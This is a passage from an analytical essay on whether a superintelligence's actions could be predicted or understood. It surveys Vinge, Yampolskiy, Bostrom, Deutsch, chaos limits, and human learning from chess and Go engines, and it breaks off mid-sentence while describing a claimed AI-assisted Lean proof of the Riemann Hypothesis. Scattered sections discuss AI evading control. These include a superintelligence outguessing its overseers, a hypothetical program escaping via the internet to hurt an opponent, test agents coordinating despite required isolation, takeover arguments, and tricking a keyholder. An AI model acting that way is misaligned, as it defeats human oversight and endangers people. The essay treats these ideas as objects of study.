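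Legg says that his results also hold for measures of complexity that count computing time. This version, which bears more directly on superintelligence, means that any forecaster with limited computing power will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more power to produce. The proof generates that sequence with a machine that runs the forecaster and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A superintelligence with a good enough model of its overseers could likewise work out their forecasts and act differently. The theorem doesn't address whether it would have a reason to, which depends on its goals. It also doesn't rule out predicting results, since a forecaster who gets every symbol in a sequence wrong may still correctly predict the outcome, such as who wins a game.

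### Options that nobody thought of

So far the difficulty has been picking the right move from a known list, but nobody can list everything that a system connected to the real world might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* deals with this wider problem.

The problem is more serious in some domains than in others. In noughts and crosses, even a superintelligent machine can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. In a slightly larger game, a machine may find moves that people miss, but people can still list all the legal moves. Outside games, there is no such list. A domain can also be larger than it looks. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a noughts-and-crosses program that isn't limited to choosing among the nine squares, because it can use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

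An agent can surprise people in this way without being cleverer than they are, because it may search among options that people rarely consider. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's test agents coordinated with one another in a way the company had not foreseen, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Such cases weaken the link between unpredictability and intelligence on which Yampolskiy's proof relies. They also show that a system can be unpredictable even to people who are better than it at most things.

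In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in plans that people would not recognise as good. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand why running river water over the walls might help. But the same person could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because that depends on facts about gases that nobody had yet discovered. A patient teacher could have explained those facts, however, so strong uncontainability doesn't imply that a superintelligence's plans would be beyond human conception.

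Yampolskiy records the usual arguments on each side. Those who expect strong uncontainability point to subjects that people understand poorly, such as human psychology, where the tricks discovered so far have often been very surprising. They also point out that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would do, although both had the same kind of brain, and ask why our generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. Sceptics reply that some domains hold few surprises. Chemists, for example, know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The sceptics also argue that if physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visible aliens would be even harder to explain.

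These arguments are compatible, since a superintelligence might have no new options in chemistry but many in persuasion. It could then achieve something remarkable by getting people to do it, without breaking any rule that chemists rely on.

### The replies to Vinge

In the 1990s some of Vinge's readers took him to mean that nothing could be said about a world with superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson collected replies, most of them from 1998, and several contributors thought this conclusion did real harm. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking seriously about the subject. He thought our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a sharp horizon.

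Bostrom gave the most systematic reply. He distinguished three claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that what followed would be unpredictable. He doubted the third, which he called very strong because it implies that we can know nothing about the world after superintelligence. If so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

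Bostrom then made his own predictions, which Yampolskiy reproduces. A superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics would help to predict their behaviour. Most ambitiously, he suggested that people might foresee the broad shape of the whole future from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. Each plausible set of values would correspond to a "track" that ends with matter arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Bostrom conceded that this might not be very informative in practice. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out what physical arrangement contains the most pleasure, or imagine what living in it would be like.

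Michael Nielsen replied that predicting a future means only that we don't give every possibility the same weight. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the polls justified a high probability. Nielsen argued that we can often make such predictions by ruling things out, for instance with the laws of physics. This modest standard makes Vinge's absolute statements look exaggerated. But a forecast can meet it and still be of little use, as ruling out faster-than-light travel would be to a government deciding what to do next year.

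Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that our assumptions about life come from evolution, large-scale physics and the strategic behaviour of mortals, and that none of these would survive. Asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen term that rejects the question. But he thought he could say that the singularity would be good, arguing that more intelligent minds would be better at working out what is good and bringing it about.

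### Aims that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's wave of colonisation doesn't depend on any particular final goal. A superintelligence might want to solve mathematical problems, make people happy or, in his own example, turn the universe into park benches, but it could do more of any of these with the matter and energy of a galaxy than with those of one planet. The general idea, known as instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. We can therefore expect a capable agent to pursue them even if we don't know what it ultimately wants.

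Arbital, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, illustrates this with a giant alien machine. If we saw superconducting cables in it, we could be fairly confident that they carry energy efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the energy is for. Although Yampolskiy stresses unpredictability, he accepts that sufficiently intelligent agents will share certain intermediate goals, and suggests that all of these reduce to a drive to become as intelligent as possible.

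The argument doesn't show that an agent will do everything that would help it reach its goal. A billion pounds would help someone make a cup of tea, since they could buy a better kettle, but people don't set out to earn a billion pounds first. The money would improve the tea very little, and earning it would take the rest of their lives. The argument is strongest for an agent that can easily acquire resources and whose goal has no natural stopping point. A system built to answer one question by Friday might not seek vast resources.

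Physical law allows forecasts based on the limits of what a superintelligence could do, whereas the argument from shared aims concerns what it would choose to do. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* argues, for example, that people understand the physics of energy so well that they will have at least considered whatever a superintelligence builds to produce energy.

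### Hard calls and easy calls

In the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". It is hard to say exactly when a new technology will arrive, but they think it is relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and predict that somebody will eventually do it. One of their examples is a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. Quirk quotes part of this example in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*.

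*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not claim to predict what the headlines about AI will say in two or ten years, or whether the world has ten years left. The one prediction it presents as easy, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book also puts this more starkly, saying that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

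*Book Review*, a long review, gives roughly the following argument. Developers train an AI system to succeed at tasks. Since persistently pursuing a target is an effective way to succeed, training tends to produce a system that acts as if it wants things. What it wants will be complicated and will differ from what the developers intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people like ice cream and use birth control. Whatever the system wants, people are almost certainly not the best means of getting it, and the system could serve its goals better by using their atoms for something else.

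This is quite different from predicting that Kasparov will win, which Yudkowsky said in his essay he could do because he knew and understood Kasparov's goals. The book describes the preferences of a mature AI as "practically impossible to predict". Its prediction therefore depends on the argument about shared aims, which has to show that nearly every set of preferences leads to the same result for us.

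The lottery is a good comparison if developers have about as little influence over an AI system's goals as a ticket buyer has over the draw. We can predict that a ticket will lose without knowing the winning numbers because we know the odds. Nobody knows the odds that a given training method will produce acceptable goals, and developers can at least choose the method and test the result. In 1998 Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, which leads to a far more optimistic forecast. Yudkowsky's forecast at the time was also optimistic, for a different reason. The forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the machine would want. A person may have good reasons to change such an assumption, but an easy call shouldn't depend so heavily on one.

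Other readers think the outcome is harder to predict than the book claims. *Book Review* agrees with most of the argument but would insert "probably" before "dies". A review in Lawfare objects that the conclusion depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

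All these forecasts also assume that a superintelligence will have a coherent goal, and those that follow the Kasparov model assume that we can identify it. Chess makes both assumptions look safer than they are, because its rules define winning. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". *Book Review* questions the first assumption, observing that people and current AI systems spend little of their time steering towards chosen outcomes and mostly follow habits and let things play out. If a superintelligence behaved the same way, it might not be steering towards any outcome that we could predict.

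The review also replies that running on habit makes sense for a mind with limited computing power, but that a sufficiently advanced intelligence without such limits would steer towards outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that what looks like strong desire is best seen as "a property of moves that win". A system that keeps going when it meets an obstacle succeeds more often than one that gives up, so training for success will favour persistence whatever the system is like inside.

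This view seems right about individual tasks. We can expect a capable system to get round obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one, and Vingean uncertainty describes our position well. It is much less clear that a system trained on thousands of separate tasks will acquire one overriding goal across all of them, since it could pursue each task relentlessly without having any particular goal between tasks. The prediction that it will take the world's resources depends on its having something like an overriding goal.

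## The view that people could understand it and that nature limits it

People who hold the third view think that humans could follow a superintelligence's plans if it explained them, and that logic and physics rule out much of what people imagine it doing. Both claims are open to question even if a superintelligence would certainly get its way. They are also separate claims, because a machine could obey every law of nature and still have ideas that no human can grasp, just as humans obey the same laws as chimpanzees but have ideas that chimpanzees can't grasp. A machine could also be able to explain itself to any patient listener and still be able to do almost anything.

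### Deutsch's universality argument

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, is the best-known defender of the first claim. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) considers the worry that AGIs might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to humans. He answers that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits.

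Deutsch's main support comes from the theory of computation. In 1937 Alan Turing argued that a single programmable machine could carry out any step-by-step procedure. Quanta Magazine (2015) notes that the machine needs enough memory and time. A modern phone and a room-sized computer from the 1950s therefore differ in speed and memory, but not in the kinds of calculation they can do. Deutsch later went further, proposing that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* gives a supernova and the Big Bang as examples.

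The argument about minds then runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking is a physical process, and so a kind of computation, whether it happens in a brain or in an AGI.
2. A human brain is universal, since a person with pencil and paper can follow any program.
3. A human can therefore carry out any computation that an AGI can, given enough time and memory.
4. Technology can supply the time and memory.
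5. Anyone who can carry out the thinking behind an idea can understand the idea.

Most of the dispute is about the last step, from computing to understanding. The clerk who works through Deep Blue's program by hand carries out every step behind a brilliant move, but he may not even know that the program plays chess. A reader in the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten they already knew enough arithmetic to perform any operation in Boolean logic, but would not have known what the operations were for or been able to work out a forgotten one again.

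Deutsch calls his argument about computation the hardware half of his case in a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*. The software half is about explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that every thinking being creates knowledge in the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as "universal explainers" and suggests that our ancestors acquired this ability in a single jump. If there is no higher ability to acquire, an AGI might guess and criticise much faster than we do, but it would still create knowledge in the same way.

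This claim is more interesting than the one about computation, but much less secure. Turing could define exactly what makes a machine universal and show how to build one, but nobody has a comparable definition of explaining. In the passages that *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces, Deutsch himself calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer.

Deutsch is less tentative with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is not speed or memory, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is close to an appeal to the supernatural. But quantum theory was just as natural before anyone on Earth could understand it. Deutsch would answer that we can explain things and chimpanzees cannot. That answers Rees only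 if there is a single threshold, and Rees suggests there may be another one above us.

The argument also applies only to machines that can offer explanations. Deutsch thinks that chess programs, for example, do not think at all. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solves the problem of quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If a machine solved the problem but could not explain its solution, we would have an answer but no explanation to understand.

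### Time, memory and other people

The proviso about speed and memory matters because an explanation could require any amount of either. Suppose a superintelligence has an explanation that takes a hundred million pages to write down and that nobody can shorten. A person who read fifty pages an hour, eight hours a day, would need just under 700 years to finish it, and would forget the beginning long before reaching the end.

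Deutsch accepts limits of this kind. He points out in the interview that he and his host will probably be dead in a hundred years, so they can't have every possible conversation. But he distinguishes such limits from limits on the kinds of program a mind can run. One reader in the forum thread objected that if your memory is too small for a theory, you can't entertain the theory, whatever we call the obstacle. Another replied that we can create more memory whenever we need it.

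Memory is easy to create but hard to attach to a person. A company can give an AI system more memory by renting more chips, but a person who buys a bigger notebook still has to read it a page at a time. Deutsch expects technology to remove this difference. He imagines somebody born without the part of the brain needed for love or for mathematical insight. An artificial device that computed the same signals could replace the missing part, and the person would then have the ability.

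This may be possible, but it changes the claim. The reader who remembered kindergarten accepted that a slowly upgraded version of the same person might come to understand anything, but doubted that this later self could explain it to the present one. So the argument from universality may show only that humans could become beings who understand a superintelligence, which is of little use to an official who has to approve its plan within days.

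Differences between people ought to be a test of the theory. Deutsch's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults were in the lowest band for literacy and, as he described it, could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had serious brain damage. In his view, they lack background knowledge or the wish to acquire it, like a colleague of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to take the lessons.

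Patel then brought up identical twins raised by different families. By his figure, their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured trait might lead the families to treat both twins alike. This reply is weak, since an unmeasured trait could explain away almost any finding, but Deutsch's view doesn't depend on it. Inherited differences in speed and memory would make twins' scores similar even if everyone could eventually reach the same ideas, and he grants that some of the mind's software is genetic too.

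But almost no result could then count against Deutsch's view. If someone fails to learn quantum theory after twenty years of good teaching, he can say that they didn't want it enough or lacked some background knowledge. He himself says that no experiment could refute the wider theory that all interesting problems are soluble. That doesn't make it false, but the differences we see between people can't give it much support either.

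### Paper, computers and colleagues

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) offer a more modest defence of human understanding in *The end of science?*, a reply to McGinn, Chomsky and others who believe in cognitive closure. They point out that we can fail to understand something either because we cannot form an accurate theory of it or because we have the theory but cannot intuitively grasp what it describes.

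Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can calculate that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and work out what shadow it would cast in three dimensions, though probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understands it.

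A superintelligence might leave us in the same position. It could give us a theory that engineers can write down, test and build things with, although nobody intuitively grasps why it is true. Boudry and colleagues think that even this intuition can come with practice. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists who have worked with quantum mechanics for years can often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Metaphors also help, because people can build new ones on old ones. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later used orbits to picture the atom.

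Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that, if we ever reach the limits of human understanding, each step will take more effort than the last, but progress will never have to stop.

They also imagine alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. Seeing that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, they conclude that the species will never understand curved spacetime. The aliens would have been wrong, even though our brains have hardly changed since. This is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from biology alone. But the example was chosen from ideas that people did come to understand, which would exclude any idea we could never understand.

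Other people are among the most useful aids to a human mind. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered a particle called the Higgs boson in 2012. A 2015 paper on its mass had more than 5,000 authors. Boudry and colleagues conclude that the scientific community understands the discovery even if no member does, and they see no clear limit to what a community can understand.

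It is unclear how much this helps the members. It helps a great deal with the Higgs boson, because a trained physicist could learn any piece of the work, and some physicists know how the pieces fit together. But suppose a superintelligence designs a new water supply for a town, and the council has to decide whether to build it. One councillor understands the pumps, another understands the chemistry, and the council has an expert on every other part too. They still can't judge whether the design is safe, because that depends on how ten thousand parts affect one another, and none of them can follow that.

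Boudry and colleagues also count computers among the things that extend our minds, since climate scientists could not do without them. But if a group that understands something can include a climate model, it is hard to see why it can't include the superintelligence. The group would then understand all of the superintelligence's ideas, because one of its members had thought of them. The claim that people could understand the superintelligence is meaningful only if some humans could grasp the important steps in its reasoning and see how they support the conclusion.

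Boudry and colleagues end by arguing that the burden of proof is on anyone who calls a mystery permanent to show that no possible combination of aids would ever bring us closer to solving it. Nobody can show that. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that some combination will always work, which nobody can show either. They conclude that pessimism is premature, which seems right and is much weaker than what Deutsch believes.

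### What no intelligence could do

The second claim is about the superintelligence's abilities and not about ours. Some tasks would defeat any mind, however clever.

Logic rules out certain general methods. For decades nobody knew whether 33 was the sum of three cubes of whole numbers, with negative numbers allowed. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Booker used a computer to find a solution with three sixteen-digit numbers. If there had been no solution, the search would have run forever without establishing that. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. A superintelligence running on a computer could search faster and settle many particular equations with ingenious proofs, but it could not have a procedure that works for all of them.

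Deutsch thinks undecidability results limit prediction more than understanding. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, we could not work out all of the function's values, but we could still write down the law and study the function's properties.

Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns has about 4 × 10^30 routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. Cleverer programs, which rule out most routes without checking each one, have found the shortest route through 85,900 points. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of towns, and most computer scientists suspect, without a proof, that there isn't one. It is usually easy to find a route only a few per cent longer than the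 best, which may be good enough for the salesman.

Physics also limits computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. A common type of encryption uses keys with 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. By Landauer's formula, a machine as cold as outer space that tried every key, erasing just one bit per attempt, would need more energy than 20 billion stars like the Sun give off in their whole lives. In principle, a computer that never erased anything would avoid this limit, and a quantum computer would need far fewer steps. A superintelligence could probably get the key more easily by tricking the person who has it.

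### Chaos

Chaos is the limit that matters most for forecasts. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially until they make a prediction useless. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos keeps the best possible performance on some tasks low, even for a mind with unlimited computing power.

Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

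t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days.

Better instruments reduce e. If they become a thousand times more accurate, the error needs about ten more doublings to reach E, because 2^10 is 1,024. Those doublings take about 20 days. Gaining another 20 days would require instruments a million times more accurate than the original ones.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days. Beyond that, they say, guesses based on past weather at the same place are better.

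A superintelligence could not keep improving its instruments forever. Heninger (2023) shows why with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between two disks is 5 cm. A ball slightly off its expected path hits a disk's curved edge at a slightly different angle and leaves in a slightly different direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

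An initial error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, after 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Nobody can start with a much smaller error, because in quantum mechanics a more exact position means a less exact speed. No intelligence could therefore predict the game beyond about a dozen bounces, even though its rules are simple enough for a school geometry lesson.

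Human behaviour may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of a whole brain. If some of our behaviour is unpredictable for this reason, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a particular person precisely over a long period. But it might not need that precision, just as a fraudster who emails a million people can make money without knowing which of them will reply.

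### Low ceilings and ample headroom

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* explains that good players deal with the game's chaos by scoring mostly on the predictable parts of the board and avoiding the rest. They catch the ball on a flipper, take aim and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A commenter on another copy of the essay remarked that control usually looks like this, and that it is better to avoid situations that take genius to escape.

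A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that somebody with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that work however unpredictable things turn out, rather than ask it to predict them. The same reader objected that Heninger and Johnson had treated two questions as one, namely whether a superintelligence would know everything and whether abilities far above human ones are possible. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, but argues that this would not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

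These replies seem right, though the room for improvement depends on the task. Someone who can place a pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces between the disks. A million times more precision would add only eight or nine bounces. The best chess programs are already far better than any human, and nobody knows how close they are to perfect play. For tasks like designing drugs or running a company, we can't say what the limit is, because nobody has come near it.

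Limits of this sort also tell us little about what is possible within them. They help us rule out some things a superintelligence might do, but not identify what it could do. A medieval scholar who somehow learned about the conservation of energy could correctly rule out perpetual motion, but would still have no inkling of antibiotics.

### Kelly and Chollet in 2017

Two well-known essays from 2017 argued for a much lower limit on intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single quantity. In his view, minds combine many abilities in different proportions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and no mind, human or artificial, is truly general. He also asked why people assume that intelligence can grow without limit when everything else in nature is finite, and why the maximum could not be close to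 the human level. He thought enthusiasts overrate thinking, because however clever a machine is, somebody still has to run the experiments, and cells take time to grow.

Kelly's point about experiments still holds, but his suggestion that we may be near the maximum possible intelligence looks weaker. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and the best possible mind is unlikely to have the same limits. Machines have also become more general than he expected. In 2017 the impressive systems each did one thing, such as play Go. By 2026 a single model could write software, work on mathematical proofs and hold a conversation in dozens of languages. Such models are still much better at some tasks than others, which is roughly what Kelly meant by different proportions. But a machine can beat people at every ability that matters for some purpose without being perfect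 at everything.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* later the same year. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, and that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on superintelligence, since almost all of those problems are patternless noise, and a superintelligence only has to be good at the ones that arise in our universe.

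Chollet did not deny that machines could match people. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a system learns something new. Language models did badly on them for years, until OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% in December 2024, and 88% using far more computing power. The following month Chollet announced his own company, which aims to build AGI.

Chollet's most interesting argument was that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. No single brain has ever designed a mind greater than itself, so he saw no reason to think that a single clever machine would. Boudry and colleagues find the same fact about extended minds encouraging, but Chollet uses it to argue that machines are limited. His argument applies to a lone machine that has to start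 from nothing, but an AI system starts with a large part of what people have written, and its owners can run a million copies that share what they learn. Those copies are closer to a second civilisation than to one clever individual, and his argument gives no reason to think that a second civilisation would stop at the level ours has reached.

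## Can people follow what machines discover?

Machines have found things in chess, Go and mathematics that people had missed. We can now look at what happened when people tried to learn from those machines, so the dispute between Wolpert and Deutsch about how far human ideas can reach no longer has to rest on arguments about paramecia and universal computers.

People may fail to follow a discovery for any of three reasons:

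- Length: the explanation is too long to read, although a person could understand any part of it.
- Unfamiliarity: the explanation uses ideas that the person has not met but could learn.
- Closure: the explanation uses an idea that no human could grasp, however good the teaching.

Length, unfamiliarity and closure are hard to tell apart at first, because in each case somebody looks at a page and can't make sense of it, but they differ in what would help. Someone who speaks only English and owns *War and Peace* in Russian could overcome the length with a summary and the unfamiliarity with Russian lessons. No amount of summarising or teaching would overcome closure. Deutsch holds that humans can think anything an AGI can, so he has to say that closure never happens.

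### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero taught itself chess. Its knowledge is stored as numbers in a neural network, and nobody had put it into words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to people.

They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it considered and rejected, and looked for patterns of activity inside the network that distinguished the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept. They kept only those that seemed new, meaning that the patterns fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones. They also checked that a student could learn each concept, by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and testing whether it then found the right moves in other positions of the same kind.

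Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions, they tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is a clear case of unfamiliarity, because the grandmasters had not found the moves themselves but improved after a short lesson that showed them moves without any explanation in words. But only four players took part, and the experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle. The experiment also defined the right answer as whatever AlphaZero would have played.

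The experiment shows that people can learn some of a machine's ideas, but it doesn't show what share. Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts their weaker program couldn't learn, and those may well have been the ones people would have found hardest.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and professionals were soon training with similar programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined the effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen, which required simulating 58 billion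 patterns of play in total. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better decision by the player.

The quality of professional players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed more often from recorded sequences of moves, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

The timing makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, but they reached the whole profession at about the same time, so the study could only compare play before and after, with no group of professionals who carried on without the programs. Shin and colleagues also graded the moves with a program much like the ones the players were learning from, so a player who memorised openings that a program rated highly would have scored well without knowing why they worked. The finding about new moves only partly resolves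 this problem, because a move that is absent from the record of past games could still have been memorised from a program.

So professionals learned what to play, and perhaps why. The best programs remained far stronger than the professionals, but that doesn't show closure either. A program's advantage comes from both better judgement and examining far more positions, and examining more positions is a matter of length.

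### The Riemann Hypothesis

The idea is easier to separate from the calculation in mathematics, because a proof is written down. The most important case so far concerns prime numbers, which can be divided only by themselves and 1. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long had a formula that estimates how many there are up to a given number. For numbers up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

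The Riemann Hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 when you count up to a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the plane of complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these points lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½.

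On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, with no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no explanatory comments. It also covered the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family used to study questions such as how many primes end in a 7.

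Alpöge did have an English version, which Claude had helped draft, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he considered it unreadable. Reading it at a page an hour, a reasonable speed for hard mathematics, would take 86 years of eight-hour days.

He was open about how much of the argument he did not understand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Other specialists agreed, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

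Alpöge still played a considerable part in the work. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a press report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

### What the checkers established

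Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on who found the proof or how. Within two days, several groups had run such checks on Alpöge's files, and they had to rule out four kinds of error.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one.

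Another possible problem was a hidden gap, since Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, or add an axiom of their own. The checkers found neither, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself might also have had a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different programmers have written kernels in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Maier reports that four separately written kernels had also accepted the proof by 22 November.

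The last possibility was that Alpöge and Claude had proved the wrong theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people had to read that statement to confirm that it was the Riemann Hypothesis. This was manageable because the statement is short and comes from Lean's public library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. Volunteers also used the new theorem to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. A weakened version of the hypothesis would probably not have been enough to derive it.

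The Lean community announced on 21 November that it had "full confidence" in the proof. A few of the longest runs were still going the next morning, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was waiting for one of them. He later took part in the verification, and in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* he called it unprecedented that mathematicians know a proof is correct but don't know what it is.

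### How the argument works

They do know roughly how it is organised. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The idea behind it is elementary. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, and a zero counts more than once if the polynomial is especially flat there. So if you can build a polynomial, not zero everywhere, that has a zero counting *m* times at each of *N* points, you know that

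*N* ≤ *d*/*m*.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each count ten times has at most 100 distinct zeros. Stepanov used this to put an upper limit on the number of solutions to certain equations.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a zero that counts ten times. Alpöge's substitute is a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. He says he and Claude came to consider the chain after working on a simpler version of the problem. He credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which is about √*x* links, or about a thousand for a sum over the primes up to a million.

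*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide with an illustrated map of the argument, divides the rest into three stages:

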